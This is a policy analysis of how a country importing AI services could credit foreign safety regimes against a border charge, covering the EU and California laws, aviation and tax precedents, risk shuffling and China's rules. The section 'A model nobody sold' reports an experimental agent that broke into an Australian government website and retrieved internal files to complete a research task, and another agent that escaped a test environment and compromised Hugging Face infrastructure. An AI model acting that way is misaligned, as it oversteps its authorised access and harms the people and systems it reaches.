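Independent checking matters because the developer knows most about a model and has the most to gain from a favourable assessment. An outsider can find out whether the company ran the tests it reported and whether its safeguards were switched on, but cannot guarantee that the model is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as stating that evaluations cannot yet work as a certificate that a system is safe.

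Enforcement is the last test because a regime can pass the other four on paper. The table applies the checklist to the two benchmark laws.

| Test | EU AI Act and its code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Binds by law | Yes, although signing the code is voluntary | Yes |
| Covers exported and internal models | Covers models on the EU market; those sold only abroad or used purely internally are largely outside | Covers both, with regular summaries of assessments of internal use |
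| Addresses severe risks | Yes, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Yes |
| Independently checked | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models; the code adds outside evaluators | Companies must describe how they use outside assessors, but no rule requires an outside assessment |
| Enforced | Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Fines up to $1 million per violation, through lawsuits by the attorney general |

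Neither law passes every test cleanly, because the EU's is weak on internal models and California's is weak on independent checks. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million in the EU but $1 million per violation in California, or 0.005% of revenue. An importer that used either law as its benchmark could hardly demand that foreign regimes pass a test its own regime fails, so it would probably have to tighten its own rules before adopting the checklist.

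The tests also differ in how much a failure should matter. If a regime does not bind, does not address severe risks or is not enforced, it gives developers little reason to reduce the danger the importer is charging for, so the importer could reasonably refuse any credit. A regime that omits internal models or relies on developers' own assessments may still prevent some harm, so a smaller credit would be fairer than none.

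### Comparing enforcement

The United States has long judged foreign aviation regulators. Its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates whether they meet the safety standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. The FAA checks each regulator's laws and whether the regulator has enough qualified inspectors, issues licences properly and follows up on the problems it finds. The FAA does not rate individual airlines.

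On 25 May 2021 the FAA lowered Mexico's rating from Category 1 to Category 2, the rating for aviation authorities that fall short of international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer use their own codes to sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights. The FAA restored Mexico to Category 1 on 14 September 2023, after working with the Mexican authority to correct the faults.

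The case shows that an importer can examine the foreign regulator directly without waiting for accidents. This is even more important for AI because crashes, though rare, eventually reveal a careless aviation authority, whereas an AI catastrophe may have only one smaller precursor or none. An importer could ask how many of the foreign regulator's staff can test an advanced model, whether they have inspected a developer's internal systems, and whether they have ever made a company change its plans.

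Evidence that a regulator has inspected companies and followed up what it found would be more informative than a count of its fines. A regulator that has fined nobody may have careful developers, or it may not have looked for violations. The record of fines is also short, since California's law took effect in January 2026 and the Commission's power to fine began that August.

Grading the law and its enforcement separately also helps. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, audits countries' rules and then assesses how well their systems achieve 11 practical outcomes. By its count, 76% of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But money launderers hide what they do, so it is hard to know how much laundering has fallen. An AI importer would face the same difficulty, because if no catastrophe happened, it would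 be hard to tell whether the foreign regime had prevented one.

### Full or partial recognition

After its review, an importer could either accept or reject the foreign regime outright, or give graded credit for the risk its rules remove. Suppose the importer charges 200 million dollars per model and fully exempts models from countries whose rules remove at least 50 of a model's 100 units of risk. If one country's rules remove 48 units and another's remove 52, developers in the first owe 200 million per model and those in the second owe nothing, although their models are almost equally dangerous. With a graded credit of 2 million per unit removed, they would owe 104 million and 96 million.

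All-or-nothing recognition also magnifies the effect of mistakes. A four-unit error in the estimate can change the bill by 200 million under the pass mark, but by only 8 million under the graded credit. The pass mark also gives a country no benefit for a modest improvement if it is far below the mark, or for any improvement if it is already above it.

A pass mark has practical advantages over a graded credit. Officials have to defend only one decision for each country, whereas a graded credit invites lobbying over every percentage point. A pass mark also gives a government just below it a strong reason to reach it. A graded credit requires an estimate of the risk removed, which could be wrong by a factor of four even for a well-understood danger.

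An importer can avoid some of these problems by giving partial recognition by type of danger. Suppose 50 million of the 200 million charge is for cyberattacks and 150 million is for biological weapons and loss of control. A foreign regime passes all five tests for cyberattacks but fails for the other dangers. If the importer cautiously estimates that the regime's rules halve the risk of cyberattacks, the credit is 25 million and the developer owes 175 million. The importer has to estimate an effect only where it has some evidence, and the foreign government knows which gaps to fill to earn more credit.

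Recognizing a foreign standard would let the importer credit everything the foreign rules achieve without investigating each company separately. But even full recognition would not justify waiving the whole charge, because the developer would still owe for its residual risk, as a domestic rival does.

The global minimum tax now has two levels of recognition for foreign tax regimes. If a multinational company has paid less than the 15% minimum in one country, other countries can collect the difference as a top-up tax. The United States wanted its companies exempt because it already had minimum taxes. On 5 January 2026 a group of 147 countries and jurisdictions published a compromise in the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026). It exempts companies from other countries' top-up taxes if their home country has suitable taxes on both domestic and foreign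 profits. If the home country meets only the conditions on domestic profits, the exemption covers only the profits its companies earn at home. In either case, a country can still collect its own minimum tax on profits that foreign companies earn inside its borders.

Some of the conditions are easy to check, such as a corporate tax rate of at least 20% in the home country. The OECD adjusts that rate for general reliefs, so a 20% tax with a deduction for a quarter of all income counts as 15%. Other conditions require judgement, such as there being "no material risk" that the country's multinationals will pay an effective rate below 15%. When the package came out, the United States was the only country on the list, according to the law firm Skadden (2026). Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* describes the package as primarily a response to American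 concerns, and PwC's *OECD publishes Pillar Two side-by-side system* finds it unclear how the more subjective conditions will apply to other countries.

A powerful exporter may get conditions that fit the system it already has. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, call the result flawed but still prefer it to abandoning the tax. The United States is also home to many of the largest AI developers, so an importer of AI services should expect similar pressure. The importer could resist that pressure better if it published its checklist before any country applied and gave written reasons for each decision.

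One of the OECD's conditions would be dangerous to copy. It requires that a country's multinationals as a group are likely to pay at least 15% tax over time, so an individual company can pay less without disqualifying its country. This may not matter much for tax revenue, since high payments by one company offset low payments by another. But if one AI developer loses control of a model, other developers' caution does not offset the harm. An AI importer should therefore judge a foreign regime by whether it can restrain the most reckless company under it.

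### Monitoring and withdrawal

Recognition can become outdated quickly. In the Data Privacy Framework case, the General Court assessed American protection as it stood when the Commission approved it in July 2023, according to King & Spalding's *Framework Intact, For Now* (2025). The Commission must monitor later changes itself, and EU law requires it to review each finding at least every four years. An AI importer would need to review its findings more often, since several generations of models can appear in four years.

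The OECD combines reports from governments with a scheduled review. A listed country must notify the group within three months of any material change to its tax system, such as a lower rate or a new exemption. The group will also study the effects of the whole arrangement by 2029, including whether companies have moved profits or headquarters to exploit it. An AI importer could use both methods and also start a new review whenever developers in the recognised country release a substantially more capable model, because rules that worked for earlier models might not contain it.

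Withdrawing recognition is harder than granting it because companies have made plans that depend on it. When the Court of Justice invalidated Privacy Shield, it allowed no transition period. Many companies could continue transferring data only because EU law also allowed them to use a standard contract in which the recipient accepts EU-style duties, as they had after Safe Harbour was invalidated. Wahl (2020), in *EU-US Data Transfers*, notes that data sent under such contracts must also receive essentially equivalent protection. An AI importer could similarly let a developer whose home country had lost recognition, or never had it, earn a credit through its own conduct by accepting independent inspections and binding safety duties by contract.

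The risk of political misuse is clearest in finance. EU law required investment firms to trade many shares on exchanges in the EU or in countries whose rules the European Commission considered equivalent. In December 2017 the Commission recognised Switzerland's exchanges for one year, then extended this by six months. Swiss financial rules had not deteriorated, but the Commission let recognition lapse on 30 June 2019 because it was dissatisfied with progress in negotiations over a general treaty between Switzerland and the EU. Switzerland retaliated by forbidding exchanges in the EU to trade Swiss shares, which brought much of the trading back to Switzerland.

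Decisions that expire automatically force the importer to review the foreign regime again, but they also let it withdraw recognition without finding any fault. If AI developers expected their credit to depend on unrelated disputes over fish or steel, the credit would give their government little reason to improve its safety rules. The law should therefore state the permitted grounds for withdrawal and set fixed review dates, with recognition continuing until the importer finds that the regime fails one of the tests.

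The importer should usually give notice before withdrawing a credit, and could reduce it in steps unless it found deception. A developer that loses an 80 million dollar credit in the middle of a contract may be unable to pass the cost on to customers. Waiting some months costs the importer's treasury money, but charging the developer sooner would not have taken its models off the market. If one of those models had become too dangerous to sell, the importer would need to ban it rather than rely on ending the credit.

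### An international certifier

Each importer could decide for itself, or a single body could decide for all of them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries that meet them. Like the FAA, it would assess governments and leave national regulators to oversee companies. To be certified, a country would have to write the standards into law and show that it could enforce them reliably.

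As an example of such standards, Trager and colleagues suggest three kinds of licence: one that developers would need for each model trained with more than about 10^24 operations, one for companies that train large models, and one for operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would carry out the inspections, which would help keep companies' technical secrets from foreign rivals. Small countries that could not afford a capable regulator could ask the organisation to inspect their companies.

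Members would enforce the system by banning imports of any goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and they might also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. In the stronger version of the plan, a country must write these bans into its own law to be certified. Governments usually find it hard to organise a joint punishment because each prefers to leave the cost to others, but here the punishment would be automatic unless governments organised to prevent it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the plan would need more political will to launch, and that the departure of an important market could lead others to leave.

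A ban puts far more pressure on a government than a graded credit does, and it spares the importer from putting a price on risk. But like a pass mark, it is all or nothing, and with all trade in AI products at stake, the threat may be hard to believe. A country whose hospitals and banks run on American models would hurt itself badly by banning them because the United States had failed to get a certificate. Withdrawing part of a credit would do it much less harm. A ban on goods with AI anywhere in their supply chains would also be very hard to police now that so many companies use AI, whereas a border charge applies only to the AI service itself.

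A developer can pay a charge and keep selling a dangerous model, so an importer might still want to ban the most dangerous models and charge for the rest. The certification plan could allow both. Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that uncertified countries would lose valuable trade "or otherwise suffer negative consequences", which could include a higher border charge.

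Governments do not appear to have taken up the plan. It was one of many proposals for international agreements on AI safety by March 2025, when Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the field. The proposals' thresholds for regulation ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 training operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, so even supporters were far from agreeing on a standard. Scholefield and colleagues favour a treaty under which national AI safety institutes would jointly oversee audits of models, security and company governance, with authority to pause development. The EU, California and New York have written their own rules without a common certifier. The closest working example may be the OECD's tax list, for which a large group of countries jointly decides which national systems qualify.

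### Treating countries even-handedly

Trade law limits how an importer may run any of these procedures. The leading case is *US–Shrimp*, the sea turtle dispute mentioned earlier. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not, in practice, make their trawlers fit a device that lets turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim but found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly.

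An importer could easily repeat several of these faults with AI. American officials insisted on their own programme and refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boat that caught it used the right device. They negotiated seriously with some countries but not others, and gave some countries three years to adapt and others only four months. Countries that applied for a certificate got no hearing or written reasons and could not appeal.

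The United States then changed its guidelines to accept foreign programmes "comparable in effectiveness" to its own, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the new guidelines against a further challenge from Malaysia. An importer of AI services that followed this ruling would accept a licensing system or a state laboratory in place of its own methods if the results were comparable. It would also consider evidence from a careful developer even if the developer's country failed the checklist.

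For services, Article VII of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) lets a country recognise another's licences, certificates or requirements, by agreement or on its own initiative. If it does so for one country, it must give others an adequate opportunity to show that theirs deserve the same treatment. It may not use recognition to discriminate between countries or as a disguised restriction on trade. Recognition may satisfy the importer's standards "in whole or in part", which fits a graded approach.

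Article VII was written for licensing service suppliers, such as foreign engineers or accountants, and it is uncertain whether it covers a credit against a tax. But a credit reserved for allies would be vulnerable in any case, because the GATS has a general rule against favouring one member's services over another's. An importer could defend a breach of that rule as necessary to protect human life. Trager and colleagues explain that WTO judges then weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. A charge with a credit restricts trade less than a ban, but the importer would still have to show that the charge reduces the risk and that any difference in credits reflects a difference in safety.

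## Which country's rules count when a model is trained, owned and run in different places?

An equivalence determination covers one country, but a model may be owned, trained and run in several. Suppose a company based in country A trains a model in B. A subsidiary in C then fine-tunes it, training it further on selected examples to shape its behaviour. Servers in D answer requests from customers in the importing country. Any of the four governments might tax or regulate the part under its jurisdiction.

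Taxes are fairly easy to combine. The importing country can add up what the developer paid each government for the model, after refunds, and credit the total against its own charge, up to the amount of that charge. Safety rules are harder to combine because each country's rules affect a different stage.

Suppose the importer again charges 200 million dollars on the model's compute. The model starts with 100 units of risk, and the importer credits 2 million dollars for each unit that foreign rules remove. All sales are to the importing country. B requires tests and security during training, which remove 24 units. D requires filters against misuse, which remove 12. A requires only a published safety plan, which removes 4, and C requires nothing. Together the rules remove 40 units, for a credit of 80 million dollars. The table shows the developer's credit if the importer counted only one country's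 rules, or all of them.

| Whose rules count | Credit ($ million) | Due at the border ($ million) | Risks the importer would overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's home (A) | 8 | 192 | Theft or accidents at foreign data centres that A's inspectors cannot enter |
| Place of training (B) | 48 | 152 | Later fine-tuning that weakens safeguards; misuse by customers |
| Place of service (D) | 24 | 176 | Loss of control during training; models that no customer uses |
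| A share for each | 80 | 120 | Gaps where each regulator assumes another has checked |

The owner's home government has the most power over the company, because it can fine the people who decide what to train and release. But a company can move its headquarters more easily than a data centre. The data centre's host country may, however, have agreed to let foreign law apply there, as Gulf states might. The place of service is the easiest to manipulate, since a company can copy a model to servers in a country whose rules look better and redirect its traffic there. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would treat a similar practice under CBAM, artificially adjusting a supply chain to benefit from a lower default value, as circumvention.

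Of these rules, only the one that gives each country a share credits everything the safeguards achieved. But the importer cannot just add up what each law achieves at its own stage. If fine-tuning in C undid 10 of the 24 units of risk that B's rules had removed, the model's risk would be only 30 units lower when it reached customers, and the right credit would be 60 million. The importer should therefore start from the model that customers use and work backwards to the laws that made it safer. It should also make the owner responsible for the whole chain, because no single regulator sees all of it.

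### Credit for a country, a company or a model

The importer must also decide whether every developer under the same law earns the same credit. Suppose one developer removes 60 units of risk from its model and another removes 20. A country-level credit based on the average of 40 would give each developer 80 million dollars, while company-level credits would give the first 120 million and the second 40 million. The country-level credit costs little to administer and rewards the government for raising the average, but it gives the first developer no more than the second.

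Letting developers choose between proving their own figure and accepting a default would be a mistake unless the default were low. If the default were the average, the careful developer would prove its own figure and claim 120 million, while the careless one would take the average and claim 80 million. The importer would give 200 million in credits for safeguards worth 160 million.

A model-level credit is even more precise, because one company can sell both a well-guarded model and a poorly guarded one. But it also lets the company put only its exported model under strict rules and keep a riskier one for domestic or internal use. Climate economists call the equivalent practice resource shuffling, in which producers send their cleanest output to the market that charges for carbon and their dirtiest output elsewhere.

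### Evidence from California's electricity imports

California has charged for the carbon in imported electricity since 2013. An importer can use a default rate of 0.428 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour or show that its supplier emits less. A Californian utility can therefore lower its charge by buying hydropower that a neighbouring state would otherwise have used, while the neighbour burns more coal. California's rules, as quoted in Legal Planet's *The trouble with resource shuffling* (2012), define resource shuffling as a scheme to get credit for emissions reductions "that have not occurred".

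*Border Carbon Adjustments When Carbon Intensity Varies across Producers* (Fowlie, Petersen and Reguant, 2021) simulated the western US grid in 2019 under both approaches. With every import assigned the default emissions rate, California's claimed emissions were 7,530 tons an hour and the whole grid's were 27,210. When suppliers could prove lower rates, California's claimed emissions fell by 63%, to 2,810 tons an hour, but the grid's emissions rose slightly to 27,890, the same as with no charge on imports.

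The actual outcome in 2019 was less bad than the simulation with supplier-specific rates predicted. Emissions across the grid were 8% lower, and California's claimed emissions were higher. Fowlie and colleagues suggest that detailed rules and physical limits, which their model leaves out, reduced shuffling.

Studies of power-plant records leave the scale of leakage uncertain. *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection* (Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu, 2022) estimates the leakage rate, the share of California's emissions cut that reappeared in other western states. Its simulation put the rate at 96% in 2013 and 83% in 2016. Its statistical estimates, which compared western plants with similar plants elsewhere in the country, ranged from 41% to 218% for 2013 and from 17% to 177% for 2016. Something other than the carbon charge may explain part of the change,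 because Californian gas plants ran less during the day, while plants in other western states ran more in the evening.

The state regulator, the California Air Resources Board, denies that shuffling has occurred. Its *Resource Shuffling FAQ* points out that two-thirds of the coal capacity once contracted to California has retired. A closed plant cannot sell its power to a neighbouring state, so this is good evidence against the crudest form of shuffling. But it does not show that the carbon charge closed the plants, or that nobody diverted existing hydropower to California.

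California tried to ban resource shuffling outright, but Fowlie and colleagues report that the ban proved impossible to implement and that officials replaced it with a list of acceptable behaviour. Cullenward (2014), in *Leakage in California's Carbon Market*, says the exemptions cover a broad series of activities. The EU now has the same worry about CBAM. Sandbag's *Strengthening the CBAM by default* (2025) warns that tracing emissions to individual plants encourages selective exports, and gives metal scrap as an example. According to EUbusiness, the Commission wants authority to act on evidence of such abuses.

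### How an AI company could shuffle risk

Unlike electricity, a safe AI model is not used up when it is sold to one country, so the developer could sell the same model everywhere. But the developer has a limited supply of the skilled staff, testing time and compute needed for safety work.

Suppose a company exports one model and keeps a stronger one for internal use. Safeguards have cut the exported model's risk from 100 units to 60, and the internal model's risk is 150 units. An importing country that charges 2 million dollars per unit of residual risk collects 120 million dollars on the exported model. If the company then moves safety staff from the internal model to the exported one, the exported model's risk falls to 40 units and the internal model's rises to 180. The border charge drops by 40 million dollars, although the company's total risk has risen from 210 units to 220.

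This still benefits the importing country if the main danger is that its own residents will misuse the exported model, but it is a bad exchange if the main danger is that the internal model will escape control, because borders would offer little protection.

A ban on shuffling would probably fail for AI as it did in California, since a company can always give an innocent reason for moving staff. A minimum standard for the whole company would be easier to enforce. The importing country would credit a model only if all the developer's models above a set amount of training compute, including internal ones, met that standard. Officials would not have to prove the company's motives, but they would need a way to find out about its internal models.

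### A model nobody sold

A model can also do harm in a country where nobody sells it. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the government agency Services Australia. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) states that the breach happened during internal training and evaluation. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the model was experimental and that OpenAI did not intend to release it. The model also lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

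OpenAI had asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it gained non-public access to the site, ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

A border charge would not have covered this model, unless the charge was on compute and the model had helped to build something OpenAI sold in Australia. Australia could instead charge every company that sells there for the risk of all its models, in proportion to its Australian sales. But if a company made 2% of its sales in Australia, Australia would charge it for only 2% of the risk from its internal models, even though an agent could do all its damage there. A laboratory with no Australian customers would pay nothing, even though its agents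 could reach Australian websites just as easily.

Other laws do not depend on a sale. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, examines how Australia's criminal and privacy laws may apply when an AI system accesses data without permission. It also describes another case, which OpenAI disclosed in July, in which an agent broke out of a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

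The credit gives an importing country more influence over internal models than the charge does. The country can refuse the credit unless the developer's home country regulates internal use, and cancel it if the developer conceals an incident. The home country's rules would have to cover small incidents as well as disasters. The Medicare breach was far below the 50 deaths or billion dollars of damage in California's definition of catastrophic risk, so Australia would not have learned of it under a law that required reports only of incidents on that scale.

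### Filing and checking a claim

An importer depends heavily on what developers and foreign regulators tell it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one case from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and staff noticed it about 36 hours later. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials. Its public statement 18 days later, as Gibson reports it, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

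A developer claiming a credit would therefore have to submit evidence beyond its own account. No procedure for such claims exists for AI, but a claim could include the four kinds of evidence in the table.

| Evidence | What it supports | What the importer can check from abroad | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment records | The tax the developer paid | Whether the foreign tax authority confirms the payment | Cheap loans and other disguised refunds |
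| Regulator's decisions | That the rules bind this developer and the government enforces them | Whether the decisions are genuine and what they required | How hard the inspectors looked |
| Evaluation results | How dangerous the model remains | Whether tests on the version sold give similar results | The condition of internal models |
| Independent audit | That internal safeguards were in place | The auditor's qualifications, methods and client list | Anything the developer withheld from the auditor |

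The claimant must also prove that the evidence is about the model it sells. The Commission's CBAM proposal would require importers that declare actual emissions to provide, where applicable, evidence of where and when a factory made the goods. For AI, an auditor could record the tested model's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files change, and check whether the model on the servers in D has the same one. The importing country would need D's permission to send an inspector. It would also have to decide which updates require new tests, because developers change their models often.

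If the importing country asks for too much proof, few developers will file a claim. The EU lets importers of electricity declare actual emissions only if they meet five conditions, including matching production to reserved cross-border capacity within the same hour. The European Commission's impact assessment found that only about 3% of electricity declarations used actual values during CBAM's trial phase, even though importers did not yet have to file proof that they met the conditions. Clean producers abroad therefore gained little from their lower emissions. California made such claims easier, and the simulations suggest that this invited shuffling. A country importing AI services could ask everyone for basic documents and require inspections only for large claims or for companies with much riskier models at home.

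Random audits would also help, but only with heavy penalties. Suppose a false claim is worth 80 million dollars and the importing country audits one claim in five. Even if every audit exposed the fraud, repayment and fines would have to total at least 400 million dollars to remove the expected gain from cheating. If audits caught only half of the false claims they examined, the total would have to be at least 800 million. The lower detection rate may be more realistic because, according to the Commission's assessment, officials typically cannot observe CBAM avoidance directly.

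### Counting one safeguard twice

When several countries regulate one model, the importer may credit the same safeguard more than once. Suppose A changes its law to require the tests and security that B already requires. The developer does the work once but can show that it complied with both laws. If the importer credited 24 units under each, it would give 96 million dollars of credit for safeguards worth 48 million. The importer can avoid this by listing the safeguards and crediting each one once, however many laws require it.

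Taxes create a similar problem when exporting countries credit each other's taxes. Suppose A taxes the model at 40 million and B at 30 million, and A lets the company subtract what it paid B. The company pays B 30 million and A 10 million, or 40 million in total. An importer that added the two tax assessments would credit 70 million, so it should ask for proof of what each government received after credits.

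A model may also face more than one border charge. If D charges the developer for importing the model and a reseller in D then sells access to it in another country, that country might charge for the same use again. Under the Commission's proposal, once countries such as Norway adopt CBAM, goods that have already cleared customs there would enter the EU without a second charge if the importer declares this. The exemption works because both sides apply the same charge. Countries that charge for AI services at different rates would have to credit what D collected on the resold services instead of exempting them.

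Importing countries could catch most double claims with a shared register that listed each payment and safeguard once, along with the share each country had credited. If the shares for an entry added up to more than 100%, at least one country would have credited too much. The European Commission already lets a foreign factory file its emissions data once in the CBAM registry instead of sending it to every customer.

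## Would China's AI rules earn a credit?

China does not appear to tax AI risk, so its developers could earn a credit only for obeying safety rules. Those rules are legally binding, and a chatbot has to clear a government filing before the Chinese public can use it, which neither the EU nor California requires. But the central regulation does not cover services sold abroad, and the filing tests mostly concern what a model may say. An importer that applied the equivalence checklist to the regime as it stands in December 2026 would probably give it no credit. A careful Chinese developer might still earn a credit for its own safeguards.

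### What the law requires

On 4 November 2026, Caixin reported that China still had no national law devoted to AI, although officials had promised to speed up work on a comprehensive one. Two days later, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), the national legislature passed several unrelated laws and ratified an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

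Most of the binding rules come from ministries. The most important are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 17 covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes ordinary chatbots. A company offering such a service must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. It can assess the model itself or hire somebody else. It sends the results to its provincial cyberspace office, along with its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, and officials can try the model before they approve the filing.

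An app that just calls a model already on the register needs only a simpler local registration. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 apps had registered, according to CCTV's *国家网信办：9—10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The table lists the other main documents and their legal status.

| Document | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding | Require a security assessment and filing |
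| Labelling measures (2025) | Binding | Require visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026 | Binding | Sets general duties to protect networks; adds a clause on AI |
| Ethics review measures (March 2026) | Binding | Require ethics committees and reviews for some AI work |
| Measures on human-like AI services (April 2026) | Binding | Regulate AI companions and similar services |
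| Opinions on AI agents (May 2026) | Guidance | Set directions for later rules and standards |
| Export catalogue for AI technology (October 2026) | Draft, with a registration duty already in force | Would ban or restrict the transfer of listed technologies |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | Describes risks and suggests countermeasures |

Some of these measures are weaker than they look. The Cybersecurity Law now mentions AI, but the new clause creates no binding duties for developers, according to *AI Safety in China #23* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The opinions on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) matter mainly as a sign of future policy. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* calls them highly significant because Chinese regulators had previously treated agents as just another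 application of language models. But Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes them as guidelines, and a regulator would need another rule to punish a company that ignored them.

The measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, do bind companies. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* finds the final version softer than the draft overall but stricter on protecting children. The measures address a real harm, but not one that a tax on catastrophic risk would cover.

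National standards marked GB are mandatory, while those marked GB/T are recommendations. The labelling rules rely on a mandatory standard. The standard for testing generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, is formally a recommendation, but a company that wants its filing approved has good reason to follow it.

Seventeen Chinese developers also signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. In October 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing it, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This may have made the model safer, but it would fail the checklist's first test because it was voluntary.

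Two drafts from 2026 could add binding duties. CCTV's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) describes a revised regulation on internet services that would let officials blacklist serious offenders and bar them from the industry. In November the National Data Administration proposed that AI companies take reasonable measures against unlawful output. Yicai's *国家数据局征求意见* (2026) reports that doing so could reduce a company's liability. An importer should not credit either draft until it takes effect.

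### Services sold abroad

Article 2 limits the 2023 measures to services offered "to the public within the territory" of China, in the translation by the law firm Han Kun (2023). It exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. According to PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the draft covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI to serve the Chinese public, directly or indirectly. The final version dropped "develops" and kept only companies that serve the public directly.

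The measures do not require a Beijing company to file a model service that it sells only to customers in the importing country. But if a foreign company offers a chatbot to people in mainland China and it breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the authorities have it blocked. So China regulates imported AI services but not exported ones. The labelling rules have the same limit because they apply to the services that earlier regulations already cover.

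Under CBAM's rules, this would rule out a credit, because the EU gives none for a carbon price that does not apply to exported goods. That reasoning only partly applies to safety standards. A tax that exempts exports collects nothing on them, but a safety rule for the home market can make exports safer if the developer sells the same model in both places.

How much safer China's rules make an exported model depends on the kind of safeguard. If the developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, the exported copy will refuse them too. A filter that scans conversations for banned words is separate software, and the developer can leave it out of the foreign version. Chinese companies have a commercial reason to do so, because foreign customers have little use for a filter built around Chinese political taboos. The law also allows a company to retrain its model for export and remove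 the built-in refusals. An importer could still give credit for safeguards it finds in the exported model, but the developer would have kept them by choice.

China is now drafting controls that do apply to exports. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Companies already have to register before they sell or license the listed technologies abroad or pass control of them to a foreign owner. A ministry spokesperson said the proposal would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. The stated reasons included preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control.

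But an importer of AI services would gain little from these controls. The spokesperson said the controls do not apply when a company uses a restricted model to serve foreigners through an app, a website, cloud software or an API, the connection through which other programs use a model. Those are the services a border charge would cover. A company that installed a restricted model abroad would need a licence, but could get one automatically if the model ran on its own overseas cloud. Even the outright bans would earn no credit, because a technology that never leaves China incurs no border charge.

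Companies that publish their models would also get automatic licences, and the controls exclude technology that is already public. This matters because many of China's best models are open-weight. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that people can use such models for any purpose, including cyberattacks. If a firm in the importing country downloads one and sells access to it, no AI service crosses the border, so no border charge is due. The importing country would have to tax the firm under domestic law. It should deduct nothing from that tax for a filing in China, because the firm can remove the model's safeguards with further training.

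The exemption for research inside Chinese companies is not quite complete, because the ethics review measures apply to organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, these organisations must set up ethics committees and review the work, and some projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need expert review. A company might therefore have to review an unreleased model. But the criteria for expert review seem better suited to a manipulative chatbot than to a model that automates AI research.

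Since November 2025, China has also required network operators to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, while California usually allows AI developers 15 days. The Chinese rule could cover the theft of an unreleased model from a data centre, but it would not normally require a company to report that its model had tried to deceive its testers.

### Severe risks and political content

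Article 4 of the 2023 measures requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, promotes terrorism or spreads false information, among other things. The testing standard divides 31 risks into five groups, none of which is loss of control: content that violates those values, discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccuracy or unreliability in services that need to be dependable.

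The standard's pass mark also suits content control better than catastrophic risk. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The harm may be tolerable if one answer in ten is offensive. But if a model refuses to help with a biological weapon nine times out of ten, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9^10).

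Content rules partly overlap with safety. A model that refuses to promote terrorism may also refuse to explain how to make a bomb, and a company that has built a filtering system can extend it to weapons. But an importer would need evidence that developers had done this, and the filing does not provide it.

China's AI rules are hard to assess partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for everything from political stability to runaway AI. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Chinese ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally from those of Western researchers because the Communist Party's political aims shape them. That is a good reason to base any credit on a rule's requirements rather than its title, but it does not show that China ignores catastrophic risk.

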